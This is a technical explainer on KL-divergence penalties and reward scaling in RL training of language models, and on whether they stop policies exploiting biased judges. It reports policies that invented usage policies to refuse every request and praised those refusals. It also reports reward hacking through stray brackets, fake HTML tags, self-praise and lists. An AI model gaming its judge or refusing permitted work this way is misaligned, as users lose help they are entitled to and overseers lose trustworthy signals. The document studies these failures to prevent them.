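With a KL target, the scale of the rewards no longer matters, but the size of a judge's bias doesn't either. Suppose a bonus for lists is the only difference in reward, lists start in 5% of responses, and the target is 1.7 nats. Lists then end up in 75% of responses whether the judge prefers them in 60% of pairs or in 51%. With a fixed coefficient of 0.1, the 51% preference would raise them only to 7%. If the policy can also raise its reward by giving better answers, the target sets only the total divergence, which is split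 between better answers and lists.

A hard budget, like the one Cohen and colleagues used, sets a maximum and doesn't push the policy toward it.

Developers can also move the reference policy. DeepSeek replaced it with the current policy every 400 steps when training its reasoning models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each stretch of training that reaches its optimum multiplies the probability of a response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. Ackermann and colleagues show that $i$ such stretches have the same optimum as a single stretch with a coefficient of $\lambda/i$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stretches, with a coefficient of 0.001, which would correspond to about 0.00004 without resets. This figure is only a rough guide because real training doesn't always reach the optimum. In a summarization experiment, Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering the coefficient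 didn't match the results of resetting the reference.

### How the penalty enters the update

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so software estimates it from the tokens that the policy samples. Most programs use one of three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post. With $u = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token, they are

$$k_1 = u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-u} - 1 + u.$$

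The first has the right average, but it is negative for any token that the policy has made less likely. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, warn that its estimates vary a lot and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. The second is never negative, but its average is wrong. The third is never negative, and it has the right average because $e^{-u}$ averages to 1 over the policy's tokens. It also usually varies less than the first.

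A good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. Changing the policy alters the divergence by changing both which responses the policy produces and the log-ratio of each response. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, so it makes responses with large penalties less likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the judge's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at every token. Unlike PPO, GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, and the software differentiates it while treating the sampled responses as fixed. The resulting gradient omits the effect of changing which responses the policy produces.

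Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimator does when developers put it in the loss:

- The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla \ln \pi$, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. The penalty adds noise and no restraint.
- The gradient of $k_2$ is $u \nabla \ln \pi$, whose average is the correct gradient of the KL divergence, even though $k_2$ itself has the wrong average.
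- The gradient of $k_3$ averages to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with the two policies swapped.

The swapped divergence is an average over the reference policy's responses. It grows when the policy stops writing what the reference policy writes, and it is much less sensitive to new behavior. Tang and Munos give the optimum under this penalty as

$$\pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\lambda\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{c - r(x,y)},$$

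where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Consider again the judge with a 60% preference, a coefficient of 0.1, and a feature that depends on a single token, such as the one that opens a list. The two optima are:

| Starting frequency | Final frequency, KL penalty | Final frequency, swapped KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.006% | 75% |

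The two penalties are about equally strong for a common habit, but for a rare one the swapped penalty loses the main advantage of the KL penalty, which is that unusual responses need a much larger reward. This is less alarming in practice because the policy still has to write the rare response before the judge can reward it. An exploit made of many unusual tokens, such as a long random string, would also still incur a large penalty, because the loss compares the two policies at every token.

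Tang and Munos also point out that a loss computed token by token leaves out how each token affects the ones after it. If an early token leads into text where the policy departs from the reference policy, the gradient for that token doesn't account for the later divergence, as it would if the penalty were in the reward.

These errors affect real training runs. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They compared four arrangements:

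| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Correct gradient; stable | Zero average gradient; often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse | Roughly the swapped KL gradient; stable |

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than the other stable arrangement. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The reward came from checking answers against known solutions, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement better restrains a policy trained with a biased judge.

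DeepSeek has since corrected the penalty in its own version of GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio between the current policy's probability for a token and that of the policy that sampled it. Differentiating this ratio restores the missing part of the token's gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) had already identified the missing ratio in GRPO. According to the DeepSeek report, plain $k_3$ gives enormous weight to tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, and the resulting noise can destabilize training. The best estimator may also depend on the kind of model. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains models that don't write strictly from left to right, spikes in $k_3$ disrupted training and only $k_2$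 worked well.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO also changes the scale of the rewards. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The coefficient's strength therefore depends on how widely the scores vary within each group, not on the judge's units. The division doesn't rescale the KL penalty, which GRPO adds to the loss separately.

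This can make a tiny bias as influential as a large one. Suppose 8 of 16 equally good responses contain lists, and a judge gives each of those 8 the same bonus. The responses with lists get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 1.14 or 0.01. If only one response has a list, its advantage is 3.9 and the others get −0.26. The gap between responses with and without lists is never below 2, the bonus that lists would get from a judge that preferred them in 88% of otherwise equal pairs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in a group of two responses, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in reward.

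A small bonus has this much influence only when the responses' scores otherwise differ little. If half the answers are correct and a correct answer earns a full point, the spread is about 0.5, and a bonus of 0.01 adds only about 0.02 to an advantage. The risk is greatest on prompts where the answers are all about equally good or equally bad. A correctness check gives such answers identical scores, so the model learns nothing from them. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, and dividing by the spread magnifies the small differences.

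*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a related problem. When seven of eight responses get the same result, dividing by the small spread makes the advantages large, so very easy and very hard prompts get more weight than evenly split ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains how variants of GRPO address this: Dr. GRPO drops the division, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. Without the division, the size of a bonus matters again. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, also drops the division because it can change which probabilities a policy learns to report.

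The division can change where training ends as well as how fast it goes. In one setting with a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group* calculated that the division would shift the final frequency of an answer by up to 0.19, and the results from training 9-billion-parameter models were within 0.01 of its predictions. The division may matter less over short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps and found accuracies of 53% to 54% with or without it. Dropping the division can also hurt when there are several rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained to call software tools used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

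### What recent recipes use

Published coefficients from 2025 and 2026 range from 0.1 to zero. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trained a model to help with peer review, used 0.1 to prevent overoptimization. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, and *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, used 0.0001. If a correct answer earns one point, then at a coefficient of 0.001 that point outweighs the penalty for up to 1,000 nats of divergence, even before GRPO rescales the rewards. Always writing one particular string of 100 random tokens would take only 691 nats. A penalty this weak does little to limit how far the policy could eventually move, so the length of training matters more.

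DeepSeek limited how long it trained against a reward model. The second stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because they found that longer training on those rewards may lead to reward hacking, the exploitation of a judge's errors. For reasoning tasks, they avoided learned reward models altogether.

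Many developers now leave the penalty out. The developers of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) did so to allow less restricted updates, and saw no overoptimization or instability as a result. They also stopped dividing by the spread of the rewards. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, has no penalty because the policy and the reference policy didn't both fit in the memory of the two processors available. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists a coefficient of zero for all its GRPO runs. The DeepSeek-V3.2 developers vary the penalty's strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

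Higher coefficients often reduce accuracy on such tasks. Shah and colleagues found this across their stable runs. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a coefficient of 0.04, once the default in the widely used TRL software, delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

The penalty can still stabilize training when the reward is accurate. Large training systems often learn from responses written by a slightly older version of the policy. In this setting, Shah and colleagues found that some runs were unstable without a penalty and stable with a coefficient of only 0.005. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when rewards were rare. The paper's main experiments penalized divergence from the policy that generated the latest responses, which steadies each update but doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

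Most of these results come from tasks where a program can check the answer, and they don't carry over easily to biased judges. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language model supplies the score. Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample, since its training included rewards from a language-model judge. But its developers measured chat quality partly with AlpacaEval, in which another language model picks the better response. If both judges were biased toward lists, using more lists would look like an improvement.

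## Has the KL penalty stopped policies from exploiting judges in online RL?

The KL penalty has prevented some complete failures in online reinforcement learning, but it hasn't reliably stopped policies from exploiting their judges. In the best-known experiment, from 2022, it did no more than stopping training early would have. In a 2026 experiment, policies exploited the judge at every penalty coefficient tested. In other work, however, policies trained with a penalty did far better than those trained without one.

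### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. For policies trained with PPO, this curve fitted their results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward since the start of training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If gold reward peaked at 20 nats, the policy would be no better than at the start once it reached about 148 nats. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so a policy at half or twice the peak's KL divergence still has more than 90% of the largest possible gain. The formula fails very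 close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The runs behind this curve had no KL penalty. The researchers then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty coefficients. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the coefficient. If the penalty had steered the policy away from the judge's errors, the penalized runs should have had more gold reward at the same divergence.

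The penalty therefore resembles early stopping. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and gold reward rose and then fell as divergence increased. With a penalty, the policy followed the same curve but stopped earlier along it. A developer could have reached the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence. The penalty is still useful when nobody interrupts a run, because less gold reward is lost. But choosing a coefficient that stops the policy near the peak is no easier than knowing when to stop training.

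The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. The objective makes this likely, because its optimum has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. In this experiment, the penalty did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider than without a penalty.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested only one size of policy and reward model. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, which slows its drift from the starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

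Gold reward depends on the training method as well as on divergence. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Even with 60,000 responses per prompt, the method reached a divergence of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a similar gain.

Ackermann and colleagues found a difference within reinforcement learning too, in their summarization experiment with reference resets. The policy had 1 billion parameters, and a separate reward model served as the gold judge. With a fixed reference policy and a carefully tuned KL coefficient, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time. With a reset every 200 steps, they won 78.1% of the time. One run with resets and a coefficient of 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward as a run without resets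 at 0.06, but clearly more gold reward. However, the larger of two Qwen models did equally well with and without resets. Still, two policies can be equally far from the start and get the same score from the judge but differ in quality, because quality also depends on the path training takes.

### The same result with a language-model judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-judge experiment with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that reasons before it answers, and it scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used GRPO to train policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

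Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gold-judge scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

The researchers tested KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when training Llama-3.1-8B with their largest non-reasoning judge, which had 14 billion parameters. The policies exploited the judge in a similar way at all five. The judge was reasonably accurate by ordinary standards, with an agreement score of 87.8 (where 100 is perfect) against the gold judge on a test set of responses from other models.

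Liu and colleagues write that the policies reached high scores from the training judge when the coefficient was larger than 0.01. It would be odd if weaker penalties had kept the scores lower, because most of their runs without a penalty reached the maximum. They probably mean that even coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 allowed high scores. If they meant "smaller than 0.01", then the strongest penalties held down the training score, but the policies still exploited the judge.

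The coefficients may also have been weaker than they look. When a judge-favored feature is the only difference between responses, GRPO's rescaling makes the reward gap at least 2 points. At a coefficient of 0.1, that gap offsets the penalty for 20 nats of divergence, which is more than the policy needs to adopt a feature that the starting model shows once in a million responses. Real responses differ in other ways, which dilutes the feature's influence, but a coefficient of 0.1 is not a strong restraint under GRPO. The experiment is good evidence that coefficients in the usual range don't prevent exploitation, but it doesn't show whether a much larger one would, or how much useful learning would still be possible with it.

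### Where the penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the final answer. In others the judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which saw the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. Rewards for correct formatting were the same in both cases. After training, the researchers measured how many test problems each policy actually solved:

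| Regularization | 0.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger policy almost stopped solving problems, although it had solved more than a third of them before training. The smaller one learned to write excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to mistakenly give high grades. With a KL penalty, the larger policy improved. This is the penalty's clearest success in these experiments, though the larger policy's figures appear to come from single runs.

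The penalty didn't make up for the weak judge. With the same penalty, the larger policy solved 72.4% of problems when a program checked the answers during training and 55.5% when the judge did. Some of that gap may come from exploitation, and some from ordinary grading errors that made training less effective. With the judge, the smaller policy solved 24.2% of problems (±1.7 points) with the penalty and 20.7% (±3.8 points) without it, a difference within the variation between runs. When the reward was accurate, the penalty lowered this policy's score by 8 points.

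The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. The researchers used a single coefficient of 0.05 on these tasks without tuning it. They did try two learning rates for gradient regularization and for the unregularized runs, and gradient regularization did better with the higher one.

The researchers tuned more carefully in a second set of experiments, which used general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training a reward model and compared the finished policies' responses with reference responses. The researchers stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 21.7%, 27.6% and 29.2%.

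These results suggest that the penalty is more than a form of early stopping, because the unregularized runs also stopped early and still did worse. Part of the penalty's lead may come from choosing the best of several coefficients, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. The lead was 8.6 points for the larger policy, where the choice was between only two coefficients, compared with five for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

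*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found that a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The paper then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it gave low scores to responses it had little evidence about. Policies trained against this reward model no longer exploited it, even without a KL penalty. That suggests the penalty had been compensating specifically for overestimated scores on unfamiliar responses. Lists are familiar, so neither the penalty nor this pessimism should do much to reduce a bias toward them.

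### Gradient regularization

The method that did best in the table penalizes the squared length of the gradient instead of limiting how far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often lie at sharp peaks of the judge's score, where a small change in the response, such as a few extra brackets, changes the score a lot. The gradient is large when a small change in the model's parameters would change the average score a lot, so the penalty makes training favor policies whose scores don't depend on such small changes.

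Their argument assumes that true quality changes gradually, so that two very similar responses can't differ much in value. If the judge scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one. Suppose the true rewards of two responses within a distance $\delta$ differ by at most $L\delta$. Call a pair sharp if it is that close and the judge's scores differ by more than $K$, where $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. The judge's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

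$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 \, P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

With $K = 3$ and $L\delta = 0.5$, the judge's scores for a sharp pair imply a preference of at least 95% for one response, while the true preference is at most 62%. The last factor is the probability that two of the policy's responses form a sharp pair. The same judge can therefore be more accurate on a policy that rarely produces such pairs.

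In practice, the software computes the gradient of the loss, $g$, then moves the parameters a small step $\varepsilon g$ and computes the gradient again, $g'$. It restores the original parameters and updates them with

$$g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g' - g),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularization. The difference $g' - g$ shows how quickly the gradient changes in that direction, and the added term moves the parameters toward flatter regions. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the method costs little. In one experiment an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

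The measurements fit the argument fairly well. In the GSM8K runs without regularization, the gradient grew as exploitation began. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization had its largest advantage when the reward model was weak. With the strongest of three reward models, resetting the reference policy did slightly better than gradient regularization. The theory applies only loosely to language models, because it assumes continuous actions with a natural distance between them, and two pieces of text have no obvious distance between them.

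Ackermann and colleagues also note that the method could fail where the judge's score is flat but wrong. Gradient regularization might then guide the policy toward the exploit, and a small gradient would wrongly indicate that the policy was not exploiting the judge. They saw no such case in their experiments and knew of no reward with this property.

A general bias toward a style may not make the score change sharply, however. If a judge gives every list about the same bonus, changing a few words in a list doesn't affect the bonus. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly describes the bias toward long responses as smooth, structured and stable across families of models. The method's success against brackets and stray tags is therefore weak evidence that it would work against lists or length.

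Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use another method to find unreliable scores. Training makes a response more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, so a judge's worst error is to get the sign wrong. They calculate how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip each response's sign, and reduce the influence of responses where a small change would flip it. The method had the highest win rate in most of their comparisons, but it probably has a similar weakness, because a consistent bias can survive small changes to the reward model. Ono and colleagues note a related problem, that using several reward models at once doesn't help when all of them favor the same spurious feature.

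### Why the results differ

The same coefficient restrains a policy differently in these studies because the researchers scaled the rewards differently. Ackermann and colleagues converted the judge's grades to a range of 0 to 2 and didn't divide them by the spread within each group. At a coefficient of 0.05, the gain from moving from the worst grade to the best outweighs the penalty for up to 40 nats of KL divergence, so their penalty was not especially strong. But once all of a policy's responses got similar grades, the reward had little further influence. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GRPO magnified the remaining differences, so a policy that already scored close to 9 still had a strong incentive to gain the last fraction of a point. This may be one reason similar coefficients prevented a collapse in one study and not in the other, but nobody has tested it by changing only the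 scaling.

Longer training gives policies more time to find exploits. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. A GSM8K run with gradient regularization took 84 minutes, but it used smaller models and different hardware. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a flaw before it clearly began using that flaw more often. A penalty that only slows this process could look effective in a short run and fail in a longer one.

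The timing of exploitation also depends on the bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a language-model judge. One copy of the judge scored each response normally, and another checked for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was present. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit the bonus for words at step 116, for the format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478, but it never exploited the bonus for blessings.

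Wang and colleagues explain the order by how often each feature appeared in good responses early in training. The favored words were slightly more common in successful responses than in failed ones, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses. Training on real quality therefore spread the words and held back the self-praise. A bias is hardest to control when it is closely tied to normal good writing, as the divergence needed to adopt a common feature also suggests.

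Researchers could use a bonus of this kind to test the KL penalty directly. According to the log-odds formula, if a feature starts in 1% of responses and adds 0.5 points to the reward, the ideal policy includes it in 60% of responses at a KL coefficient of 0.1 and in 2.7% at 0.5. These figures assume that the responses are otherwise equal and that the software doesn't divide rewards by their spread.

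The number of problems an exploit works on also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a model small enough that the probability of every answer could be calculated. The model had about 100,000 parameters and solved 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's total number of errors constant.

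In theory, the penalty coefficient does not change the proportion of right answers among those the checker accepts, because right and wrong accepted answers earn the same reward. A stronger penalty makes both kinds rarer, so it also limits real improvement. At a coefficient of 0.3, a reward of one point multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by 28. If the checker accepted 2% of the model's answers to a hard problem at the start of training, it would accept only about 36% at the end.

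Real training changed the mixture of accepted answers even without a penalty. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When a different wrong answer was accepted for each problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the 63 other problems discouraged that answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. With three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that such differences could explain why earlier studies of exploitation disagree. Their results predict that errors like stray brackets, which confuse a judge on almost any problem, will spread.

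*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that a KL penalty only marginally changed the behavior of policies searching for loopholes in systems of rules. Rules with loopholes differ from a biased judge, but in both cases an exploit still earns reward under the penalty.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a small model trained to check answers with the original model it was made from. The trained checker was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The trained checker accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

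The studies also measure exploitation differently. On GSM8K, a policy counts as exploiting its judge if its grades rise while it solves fewer problems. This measure would miss a policy that solved the problems but put every solution in a list. On AlpacaFarm, any style that GPT-4.1 Nano favored counted as quality.

Wang and colleagues found a clear example of this problem. A policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, while a policy trained without any added bias scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses (10.5 against 8.5).

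Even a strong gold judge can miss exploitation. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, which would normally mean that training had worked. They then inspected more than 100 responses from one such policy and found that every one refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added a note praising the refusal. The same policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

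These runs had no KL penalty, and the comparison of KL coefficients covered only the non-reasoning judge. The starting model should very rarely produce elaborate fake refusals, so this is the kind of exploit a KL penalty is most likely to prevent.

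## Why does a KL limit fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

A KL limit fails against heavy-tailed errors because a judge's largest errors can grow much faster than the divergence a policy needs to reach them. Making a response 1,000 times as likely adds only 6.9 to its log-ratio. If the judge overrates some very rare responses by thousands of points, a policy can earn a large reward by writing them occasionally while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Most reward models that researchers have measured don't seem to make such errors on ordinary responses, but researchers can't rule them out from these measurements.

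### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail. A draw from it exceeds the mean by more than 5 standard deviations about 3 times in 10 million, and by more than 10 about 8 times in $10^{24}$.

A heavy tail thins out much more slowly. Suppose a judge's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for any $t$ above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 responses, and an error above 20 once in 8,000. Doubling the threshold makes an error above it 8 times as rare, however large the threshold already is.

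Formally, an error $X$ is heavy-tailed if, for every $s > 0$,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{st}\, P(X > t) = \infty.$$

In other words, the tail eventually lies above every exponential curve $e^{-st}$, however slowly that curve falls.

### A large reward for almost no divergence

The $t^{-3}$ error has a mean of 1.5, and errors above 1,000 average 1,500. The reference policy writes responses with such errors once in a billion times. Now take a policy that writes them 1% of the time, in their original proportions, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average error rises by about $0.01 \times 1{,}500 = 15$, and its KL divergence is

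$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy can get the same increase with even less divergence by using larger errors more rarely. The last column of the table shows the largest increase that the same divergence could produce if the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.87.

| Errors above | Starting probability | New probability | Increase in average error | KL divergence in nats | Largest increase for a normal error |
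|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

For a threshold $t$, the new probability is $10/t$ and the divergence is roughly $(10/t)\ln(10t^2)$. The logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks toward zero. Chi-squared divergence depends on the density ratio itself, not its logarithm, so it would grow down the table.

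The limit for a normal error follows from the optimum of the penalized objective. No policy can do better on that objective than $\pi^*$, whose value is $\lambda \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\lambda}$. For a normal reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this value is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. So for every policy and every $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

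The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Mroueh (2024) proves this limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* for every reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and points out that no training algorithm can exceed it. Under this limit, increasing the normal error by 15 would take 150 nats.

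With a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, so the argument gives no limit. The penalized objective also has no maximum. Even with a penalty coefficient of 100, a policy that only produces responses with reward errors above 10,000 gains about 15,000 points of reward and loses only 2,763 to the penalty. If the errors are all above 100,000, it gains 150,000 and loses 3,454.

### What the theorems say

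*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves in general that if the judge's reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the construction above. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can raise the probability of every high-scoring response by the same factor. The divergence between the new policy and the reference policy then equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

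Such a policy gains almost nothing in true quality if quality is light-tailed. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise average quality by at most 0.024, whether the judge's score rises by 15 or 15,000. Catastrophic Goodhart is the paper's term for this outcome, in which the reward grows without limit but quality is no better than at the start.

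The name is a little misleading, because the same limit prevents average quality from falling by more than 0.024. The policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, so the main failure in this example is that training achieves nothing. The rare responses that earn the reward could still do serious harm if the quality distribution has a heavy lower tail.

The paper also has a more encouraging theorem for light-tailed errors. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Then the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty coefficient falls to zero. This happens because the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ in the optimal policy splits into one factor for quality and another for error, so when the two are independent, rewarding error doesn't interfere with rewarding quality.

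For example, suppose quality and error are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At a KL coefficient of 0.5, the optimum raises average quality by 2 and average error by 8, at a divergence of 10 nats. With a perfect judge, the same improvement in quality would take only 2 nats. The other 8 nats go toward raising the error, but quality still improves.

### Would training find such a policy?

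The theorem proves that these policies exist, not that training would find them. In the $t^{-3}$ example, a run that samples ten million responses has only a 1% chance of including one with an error above 1,000, but it would include about ten with errors above 100. The exploit in the table's top row is therefore a more realistic danger than the one in the bottom row, and it still needs only 1.06 nats of KL divergence.

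The outcome also depends on how developers apply the limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that with a fixed coefficient, reward and KL divergence will more likely both grow than divergence will shrink to zero. If both grow, quality might improve too. The paper predicts worse results from a cap or target on KL divergence. It bases this on a toy model in which a policy can adjust its quality, how often it exploits the judge, and how large an error it exploits. Under a cap, the policy can switch to larger errors with little extra divergence and give up quality to stay within it. The researchers expect the quality gain to end up near zero, but they don't prove it.

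GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, which weakens the effect of a single extreme score. But that score also makes the spread so large that the differences among the other responses' scores almost disappear, so the policy learns little from them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made a judge's scores heavy-tailed to test what happens in practice. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the gold reward. Before training on the proxy scores, they raised the absolute value of each score to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, but the order of the responses stays the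 same.

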